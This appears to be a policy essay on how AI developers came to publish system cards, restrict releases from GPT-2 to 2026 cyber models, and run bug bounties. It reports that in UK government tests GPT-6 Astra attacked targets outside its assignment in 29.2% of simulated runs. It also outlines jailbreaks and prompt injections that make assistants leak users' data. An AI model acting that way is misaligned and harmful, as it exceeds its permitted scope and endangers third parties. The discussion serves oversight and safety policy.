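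Meyer and Rowan argued that people inside a decoupled organisation often believe in its stated aims and work informally to achieve them, sometimes by breaking its own rules. They therefore did not regard decoupling as simple fraud. They also took no position on whether it was good or bad for society overall. A safety team might do careful work that never appears in the published policy, so neither a weak policy nor a strong one proves what the developer does in practice.

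Decoupling makes a rapid cascade easier to explain. If a company can get most of the legitimacy from publishing a document while avoiding most of the burden of following it, its threshold in Granovetter's model will be lower. The practices that spread fastest may therefore be those that companies can most easily adopt without changing what they do. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in one industry to end up with similar formal structures but quite varied practices. A researcher who compares only published policies could therefore find strong evidence of copying and still not know whether any company's conduct had changed.

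## How did publishing a system card become expected of a developer?

The system card grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish one or two pages about it. Eight of the nine authors gave Google addresses. They were worried about biased models rather than catastrophes. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could hardly have learned this from the documentation, which contained very little about how well a model worked.

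Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine headings for a model card: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Above all, they wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. They compared this to car crash tests, which included female dummies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries. They also wrote sample cards for two programs, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

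Mitchell and colleagues also gave developers a selfish reason to publish. A card helps customers pick the right model, and if cards became standard, customers could compare models. Each new card would then make the next one slightly more worthwhile, so a developer's choice to publish would depend partly on how many others already had, as in Granovetter's threshold model. But they also said that developers didn't have to reveal proprietary training techniques.

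### From model cards to system cards

OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in 2019 and credited Mitchell and colleagues with the idea. Meta used most of their headings in its model card for LLaMA, which it released in February 2023, a few weeks before GPT-4. Anthropic published a model card with Claude 2 that July, xAI published a brief one for Grok-1 in November, and Google included one in its December report on the first Gemini models. By the end of 2023, all five companies had published a card for a language model.

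Rivals could therefore all have taken the idea of documenting a model from the same paper, without needing the GPT-4 system card. They could also have hired people who already knew how to do it. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, lists a school lesson and an online ethics course on writing them, as well as a web tool from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, also promoted documentation. DiMaggio and Powell called this kind of spread through a profession normative isomorphism. Developers that share their models openly also had a commercial motive, because the same analysis found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads.

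OpenAI's main contribution was to cover dangerous capabilities in the card. None of the nine headings in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is about whether a model could copy itself or help someone build a weapon, but the GPT-4 system card covered both.

Rivals' later system cards cover much of the same ground as OpenAI's GPT-4 card, but they may not have copied it directly. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4, Google and other leading developers made voluntary promises at the White House. They agreed to publish reports on major new models that covered safety evaluations (including tests for dangerous capabilities), limitations, effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. This list closely matches the contents of the GPT-4 card. If officials or companies used the card as a model for the pledge, OpenAI influenced its rivals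 through the government. But the list may have come from general expert opinion, in which case OpenAI was only the first to do what everyone was about to agree on.

Cards changed again once companies had frontier safety frameworks, because a card was a natural place to report the results of a framework's tests. In April 2025 OpenAI published a card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, the first card under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It reported that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of the three risk categories OpenAI tracked. The *GPT-5 System Card* treated one of the GPT-5 models as High in biology and chemistry.

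Anthropic called its documents model cards until 2024, then switched to OpenAI's term, "system card", with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The switch is a small sign of imitation because Anthropic had no obvious need to make it, although the new term arguably better describes a document that covers safeguards as well as the model.

### The late and missing cards of 2025

By 2025, journalists treated the release of a leading model without a system card as news. In late March, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, claiming that the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and contrasted Google with "Anthropic, OpenAI, and even Meta".

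*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three sets of promises that Google appeared to have broken: the White House pledge, a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, and the Seoul commitments. Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer when they asked whether British or American government testers had evaluated the model.

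Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, including one "coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, described the card as six pages long and quoted Google's reply that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

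Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's documentation "meager". The card left out key results, such as what happened when testers tried to get bioweapon instructions from the model. Bankston suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety testing or had decided to withhold the results until all its users had the model.

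Google appears to have published a longer report in late June, but the complaints continued. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter published by the activist group PauseAI. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name the agencies and other outsiders involved in testing (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, a point Google had declined to confirm in April.

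When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it gave a different explanation for not publishing a safety report. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI had judged GPT-4o safe enough to release, but without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 was also safe enough.

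Jurinčić, a researcher at the security company SplxAI, also questioned the distinction. CyberScoop reported that Jurinčić expected many businesses to move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI kept comparing the two. A model can reach many people even if it is well behind the frontier.

OpenAI never published a separate system card for GPT-4.1, but on 14 May it opened a website, the Safety Evaluations Hub, that included some test results for the model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025), OpenAI described these as a subset of its safety results and presented the site as part of a wider effort to communicate proactively. The site may therefore not have been a response to the critics, though the timing is consistent with one.

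Other companies' records that year were mixed. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, weeks before publishing its card. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but experts criticised it for being about as short and lacking in detail as Google's.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all, and this time the complaints came from competitors' staff. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless and said that it broke with the practice of other major developers. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August.

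### Were the excuses evidence of a norm?

None of these companies argued that a developer may release a leading model without documenting it. Google disputed when a card was due, OpenAI disputed which models needed one, and xAI's adviser pointed to tests that the company hadn't published. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test of justifications, these responses are fairly good evidence that all three knew people expected a card. Google and OpenAI were also arguing about how to apply the norm rather than whether it was right, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think that type of dispute usually strengthens a norm.

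However, Google and OpenAI had both promised in writing to publish this information. A company accused of breaking a promise will defend itself whether or not its industry has a wider norm, and most of the critics talked about promises. The better evidence of a norm comes from people who appealed to what other developers do, as Transformer's writer did when he compared Google with its rivals and Marks did when he criticised xAI.

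The claim that a preview doesn't need a card was weak from the start, because OpenAI (2025) had published a system card for GPT-4.5 on 27 February, when that model was a "research preview". OpenAI could have reused its GPT-4.1 excuse for minor updates, but that November it published the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), even though the safeguards were largely the same as those for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 therefore looks more like an exception than the start of a retreat from publishing cards.

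Google waited three weeks and then published six pages, and the only penalties were some bad press and a letter with no legal force. The episode suggests that by 2025 developers were expected to publish something, but that expectations about timing and content were much weaker, which allows the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

### How much do developers disclose?

OpenAI still publishes system cards for new versions of its chat models. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (4 May 2026) covers disallowed content, simulated conversations about mental health, health questions, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads).

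For a comparison between companies, including Chinese ones, the most systematic source is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. In the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The indicators fall into three groups:

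- 34 on what goes into building a model, such as data, labour and computing power.
- 30 on the model and its release, including risk evaluations, outside testers, release stages and risk thresholds.
- 36 on how people use the model and how the company monitors it, including whether a bug bounty covers it.

Seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six themselves, with an AI agent to help find documents and a person checking everything it found. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, and the companies formed three clusters:

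| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored 32 and 26. Both release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. Releasing weights does not guarantee that a developer will explain how a model was made or tested. IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all release weights, but the first two averaged 81 and the other three averaged 30.

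The average fell from 58 in 2024, but this overstates the decline in disclosure because the researchers had replaced many of the indicators and made others harder to satisfy. Participation also dropped, from 74% of the companies contacted to 30%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher. Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

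A company can publish a system card and still score low, because many indicators, such as water use and the cost of the model, have little to do with safety. Wan and colleagues found that companies do tend to disclose their evaluations of capabilities and risks. Outsiders often can't check those evaluations, though. Companies gave few details of their methods, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so a model may have scored well because the questions were in its training data.

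The index also shows how far cards have moved from the 2018 proposal. Mitchell and colleagues put basic facts about the model first, but Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing this kind of information, which includes a model's size and architecture. The frontier developers among them now report on dangers that the 2018 paper never mentioned, but leave out facts that it treated as routine. They probably omit these facts because rivals could use them, and Mitchell and colleagues had allowed omissions for that reason.

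Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all in the middle cluster, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. This would fit a norm that sets a minimum but doesn't earn companies esteem for exceeding it. But DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the same cluster and aren't members, so membership can't be the whole explanation.

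The researchers also found that Anthropic and OpenAI disclose very similar things. Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, and some that OpenAI didn't. The two exceptions were the bug bounty and the policy on keeping and deleting data. The companies may copy each other, but the overlap could also arise because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and the two compete for many of the same customers.

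### Risk Reports

A system card describes one model, or a few related ones, at release. It leaves out models that a company uses only internally, and it rarely includes a judgement about whether the company's work as a whole is safe. Anthropic (2026) introduced the Risk Report to fill these gaps, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. It had tried the idea in May 2025 with a Safeguards Report, which it found useful both internally and for explaining risks to the public.

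Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is supposed to explain how its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in place relate to one another, and to estimate the overall risk. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports cover all of Anthropic's public models, plus internal ones that it thinks could pose significant additional risks. Anthropic must also give its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models, and assess how much risk it adds to what already exists. It could therefore report that the risk from the whole industry was unacceptably high and still release its own model.

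Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, as Williams and Freund point out. It decides what to redact, and it must get outside review only if it has significantly redacted a report and the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. No current model met that condition in February 2026, although Anthropic said it was already running trial reviews.

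When Williams and Freund updated their analysis in March 2026, they wrote that no other frontier developer covered internal models and explained its decisions to proceed "in a structured way", and they hoped that others would adopt the reports. One month was too short to expect this, because a first report takes a good deal of work.

If rivals publish something similar, it will be hard to tell whether they copied Anthropic. Williams and Freund note that a Risk Report broadly matches what California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI developers already expect companies to report to the authorities. A rival could assemble much the same document from its legal paperwork. There would be stronger evidence of copying if a company published what the law only required it to send to a regulator, particularly if it included an overall judgement of risk and its reasons for going ahead.

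## Did staged release spread by example or because risks rose?

Publishing a system card takes some staff time and gives up a little secrecy, while holding back a finished model loses a developer customers or, as OpenAI found in 2019, the goodwill of other researchers. A company that only wanted to look responsible would therefore be more likely to publish a card than to restrict a release. Yet restrictions have come in clusters. A few research groups held back their own text generators in 2019 after OpenAI had held back GPT-2, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted new models as AI systems became much better at finding security flaws.

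### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI did not set out to release GPT-2 in stages. When it withheld the full model in February 2019, it promised to discuss the decision again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, it moved to what it called a "staged release" only in May. It published the four versions on these dates:

- 14 February 2019: 124 million parameters
- May 2019: 355 million
- August 2019: 774 million
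- 5 November 2019: 1.5 billion

OpenAI at first miscounted the two smaller versions as 117 million and 345 million, hence the 345 million that AI21 Labs matched.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could build a model like GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. In May it began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security. It released the medium version partly because it thought many others could already train something similar. On this reasoning, holding a model back is useful only until others can build one like it.

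By November, OpenAI had results from its partners. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The medium version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

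OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. We can't tell whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little to prevent. Other developers had released larger models since August, so the last delay did little to limit access to the technology. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway, to give developers of future models a test case.

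### Who followed, and who objected

The best evidence that OpenAI's example spread comes from that summer. In August, OpenAI reported that two teams had "explicitly adopted similar staged release approaches". One was at Hugging Face, and the other, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, withheld the larger versions of Grover. OpenAI had an interest in making this claim, but AI21 Labs' choice of model size supports it. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size model.

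Two master's students at Brown University soon replicated GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how the students adapted Grover's code and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, although neither had worked on language models before. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult when it wasn't, and that large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

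Connor Leahy, who had also trained a replica, decided not to release it. It turned out weaker than GPT-2, but he wrote in an *Addendum* that someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing it would undermine his message. Leahy and the Brown students faced much the same risk, but only the students released their model, so the risk alone doesn't explain who withheld a model.

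Many academics disliked OpenAI's decision from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described language researchers' reaction the day after the announcement as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special. François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. VentureBeat noted that outsiders couldn't fully check OpenAI's results. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios, in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, that the decision felt like a compromise that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long term. Hugh Zhang made a similar case in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*.

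*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, questioned the assumption behind much of this criticism, that wider access to AI is good in itself. The critics were probably right that GPT-2 did not justify much caution, but OpenAI also wanted a procedure ready for later models that might. Looking back in 2024, Jack Clark, who had worked on the release and was by then at Anthropic, compared predicting AI risks to trading shares, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

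### From model sizes to interfaces

Staging by size soon gave way to other kinds of control. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the options into six levels, from closed to open:

1. **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the model, as with DeepMind's Gopher.
2. **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases it in steps, as with GPT-2.
3. **Hosted:** people use it through a website or app that the developer runs, as with Midjourney's image generator.
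4. **Cloud or API:** customers connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), as with GPT-3.
5. **Downloadable:** people can run the model themselves, but the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
6. **Fully open:** the developer publishes every component, as with BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers.

A developer can also limit any of the middle levels to approved users. This works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can cancel a user's account, because it can't recall weights once someone has a copy. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days into the hosted stage.

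OpenAI gave outside developers access to its API in June 2020. An API lets a company watch for misuse, limit how much each customer can generate and cut off anyone who breaks the rules, and it also lets the company charge for use. Tech Policy Press reported that customers paid between a tenth of a cent and 7 cents for about a thousand words from GPT-3, and that only Microsoft, apart from OpenAI itself, got access to the underlying model. OpenAI later wrote that misuse often differed from what it had feared most, and that basic safety research made its systems more commercially useful.

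The overlap makes it harder to trace OpenAI's influence. Solaiman found that restricted language models became more common after GPT-2, especially among powerful models from large companies. But a company that wanted to sell its model, or hide it from competitors, would have restricted access even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full. Google and DeepMind accounted for most of the fully closed systems, whereas OpenAI more often chose something between closed and open, so even if OpenAI influenced them, they didn't copy its method. Developers also remained fairly open with models of up to about six billion parameters, four times the size of the GPT-2 model OpenAI had withheld.

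### Shared principles and open weights

OpenAI, AI21 Labs and Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, all sold access to their models through APIs. On 2 June 2022, they published the *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment*, a statement on how to do this responsibly. According to a summary by Plushcap, its main recommendations were to enforce rules against misuse, evaluate models and address their known weaknesses, and seek diverse views. The statement also asked providers to set high standards for the working conditions of people who review model outputs.

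None of these recommendations is to release a model in stages. AI21 Labs said the principles came from the companies' experience with APIs, though the companies hoped that developers who published their models would find the principles useful too. The statement is therefore better evidence of a shared standard for running a service than of a norm against immediate release. Its signatories were acting as norm entrepreneurs. So were the Partnership on AI, which had its own project on publication norms, and the researchers Alex Tamkin and Deep Ganguli. According to Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022*, Tamkin and Ganguli had urged leading developers in 2021 to set norms "that others may follow".

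Other developers followed the older norm of open publication. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, released its language models GPT-Neo and GPT-J along with the training data. Meta offered its OPT-175B model for download. Both had seen OpenAI's example and chosen differently, in some cases because their organisation existed to promote openness. In 2023, Solaiman thought it unclear whether these developers would put pressure on the closed companies.

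Staged release also gives a developer power over its critics. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, pointed out that outside auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It suggested that a neutral board decide who gets access first. No such board chose the users in the restricted releases of 2026.

### The restricted releases of 2026

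In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model, through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar tools.

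The model could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws by itself. *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, reports that the model had also saturated the standard capture-the-flag tests, in which players break into practice systems. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 further partners. That total depends on how much software the partners scanned, so it isn't a standard measure of the model's ability, but it is far more concrete than the evidence OpenAI had about GPT-2.

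A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for security work, only to the highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that it said covered thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 "high" in cyber capability, but The News International reported in *OpenAI unveils restricted cybersecurity AI model after Anthropic Mythos* that the company thought its safeguards were good enough to deploy its current models broadly. The Cyber version needed tighter control because OpenAI had trained it to refuse fewer security requests.

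In June the US government became directly involved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted a new model at the Trump administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. Export controls had interrupted access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations once the government agreed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted organisations.

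GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the cyber level above "High". It released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

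The UK AI Security Institute had tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. The test measured both skill and a tendency to exceed instructions, so we can't compare the result directly with the flaws that Mythos found.

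Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted initial access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A developer may limit a launch because it is worried about hackers or because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone at once, so a limited launch isn't enough to establish the motive.

In November, OpenAI restricted another model, initially releasing GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about cyberattacks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. On 30 November, Anthropic went further and delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week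 delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

### Example or danger level?

Rivals may have restricted their models because Anthropic had restricted Mythos. Alternatively, each may have acted when its own model became dangerous enough. OpenAI's record is detailed enough to compare with what each explanation predicts:

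| | If OpenAI followed Anthropic | If OpenAI responded to its own models | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Restrictions begin after April 2026 | Restrictions begin when its models become dangerous | Began its access programme in February |
| Choice of users | A short list of partners, as in Project Glasswing | Whatever suits its own products and policies | Verified thousands of people and sorted them into tiers |
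| General-purpose models | Withheld from the public, like Mythos | Public if the safeguards seem adequate | Supported broad deployment of GPT-5.4 and planned a public version of Astra |

The strongest evidence against simple copying is that OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, before Anthropic's restricted release. If dates alone showed imitation, they would show Anthropic copying OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* notes that the programme began after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable cybersecurity model. It gave participants powerful models for defensive work and was backed by $10 million in API credits.

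OpenAI also rejected part of Anthropic's approach. When it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which The Standard covered in *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model*, it said that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI may have been defending its own product against a competitor's, but it would have had little reason to criticise how Project Glasswing chose its members if it wanted to benefit from the project's legitimacy.

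Anthropic's example may still have affected the timing. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber only a week after Mythos, when a restricted model would attract a lot of attention. A week is too short to build such a model, and Axios had already reported that one was coming, but it is long enough to move up an announcement. The Mythos release may also have made OpenAI more willing to call a later model Critical, since each company sets its own danger levels and judges when a model has reached them. The two explanations are therefore harder to separate than they appear in the table.

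Both companies could also have drawn on the same earlier experience. Clark helped write OpenAI's May 2019 update on sharing GPT-2 with security partners before he co-founded Anthropic. By 2026, staff at both companies were already familiar with the idea of restricting a powerful model to people who can prepare for its misuse, so neither company needed to learn it from the other.

The contrast with 2019 also supports the view that rising risks explain the more recent cases. In 2019, OpenAI's example persuaded a few groups to hold back models for which nobody had strong evidence of misuse, and within months other developers were releasing larger ones. In 2026 the companies could cite thousands of serious flaws, and the restrictions lasted longer. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic would not make Mythos widely available until its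 safeguards were "highly robust". Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI would therefore probably have restricted its most dangerous cyber tools in 2026 even without Mythos, though perhaps slightly later and with less publicity. The case for either explanation is much weaker for Google, because the timing of the Argon launch fits both. Neither explanation fits the June releases very well, because OpenAI restricted its model that month at the government's request. Such a request can make two rivals behave alike even if neither is copying the other and their models are not equally dangerous.

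## How did bug bounties reach AI safety?

AI developers took the bug bounty from software security, whereas they worked out staged release largely for themselves. Google has paid outsiders for reporting flaws in its websites since November 2010, and Meta started its own programme the following year. Meta (2021) counted more than 150,000 reports in its programme's first ten years and had paid for over 7,800 of them, or about 5%.

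*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes the early relationship between software companies and outside security researchers as antagonistic. Someone who found a flaw could tell the company, publish it or sell it to an attacker. A bounty made it legal to tell the company and paid people for doing so, which gave the company time to fix the flaw before the public heard about it.

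When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it could buy or borrow most of what it needed. It rated flaws on a scale from Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, and adapted its policy from disclose.io, a project that offers standard terms for such policies. Anthropic and xAI chose a rival platform, HackerOne. Two developers' bounties may therefore look alike because of the platforms, or because both companies hired security staff who had run bounties before.

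### Paying for bias

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and colleagues had suggested a different kind of bounty, in which AI developers would pay outsiders who found bias or safety problems in a system's behaviour. Journalists and civil society groups had uncovered many of the known cases of bias, and some users had turned to social media to get a company's attention. Brundage and colleagues hoped that people would report problems directly to developers if developers paid them.

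They left several questions open, including how much to pay for problems of different severity, how to judge submissions and when to make them public. They also warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to provide much assurance. They thought a developer should sometimes pay for a report even if it had no fix ready, because users benefit from knowing a system's limits.

Twitter tried the idea the next year. Users had complained in 2020 that Twitter's image-cropping software treated some groups unfairly, and the company's own study confirmed this. Twitter published the software's code and, from 30 July to 6 August 2021, invited anyone with a HackerOne account to look for further harms in it (Twitter, 2021). Tech Brew (2021) reported $7,000 in total prize money. The winner showed that the software favoured faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned. Another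 entrant found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the hardest part of running the challenge was deciding how to score entries. The rules had to be concrete enough to compare entries, but broad enough to cover harms that nobody at Twitter had thought of.

Twitter said it wanted to "set a precedent" for the industry, but it called the contest a one-off and kept it separate from its security bounty. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) cites later bias bounties from Bias Buccaneers, Humane Intelligence and the US Department of Defense. None of these is a frontier developer, so Twitter's example seems to have had little direct effect on the companies that are.

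### What the companies pay for

Microsoft opened a bounty for its AI products on 12 October 2023, and Google extended its existing programme to AI two weeks later. OpenAI had opened its own bounty about six months earlier, but the timing is weak evidence that Microsoft and Google copied it, since both had run bounties before. Google (2023) also presented its expansion as fulfilling a promise it made at the White House that July.

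The table compares the six companies' programmes.

| Programme | Start | Is harmful model behaviour in scope? | Top payment | Who may take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | April 2023 | No | $20,000 at launch | The public |
| OpenAI, safety | March 2026 | Partly: covers hijacked or harmful agents, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI, biology | August 2025; ongoing since July 2026 | Yes, universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
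| Anthropic, model safety | Before August 2024, by invitation | Yes, universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI products | October 2023; separate programme since October 2025 | Partly: covers some attacks on other users, but not jailbreaks | $30,000 | The public |
| Microsoft, Copilot | October 2023 | Only if it affects security | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | The public |
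| Meta, including AI | 2011; generative AI since 2023 | No, only privacy and security flaws | $300,000, for one privacy system | The public; by invitation for the $300,000 system |
| xAI | In place by early 2026 | No | $20,000 | The public |

Meta offers $300,000 for flaws in Private Processing, a secure system used by WhatsApp, not for flaws in its language models. The $30,000 figure for Google comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives $20,000. The $7,500 figure for OpenAI's safety programme comes from *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, published by the news aggregator Briefly.

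Companies outside this group offer less. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined disclosure policies at 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Flaws that resemble ordinary security problems, such as model extraction (90%) and prompt injection (71%), were usually in scope. Jailbreaks were in scope only 27% of the time, and hallucinations 17%.

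### Why harmful behaviour is harder to pay for

Most security flaws let an attacker reach something that belongs to someone else. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all pay for reports of some prompt injections because hidden instructions can make a victim's AI assistant leak her data or alter her account. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user attacks the model in his own session, so nobody else's account is affected. If he uses the answer to hurt people, those people may never have used the product.

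Jailbreaks are also hard to define and reproduce. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that people give language models instructions in ordinary language, which makes it hard to say what counts as a bug. The same prompt can also produce a harmful answer one time and a harmless one the next. OpenAI gave a different reason for excluding model safety problems from its first bounty, saying that they are not discrete bugs it can fix directly.

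The innovation was therefore to offer bounties for reports of harmful model behaviour despite these difficulties. A developer that does so has to decide which answers are harmful, how reliably someone must produce them and what would count as a fix. Developers could not simply copy these rules from security bounties.

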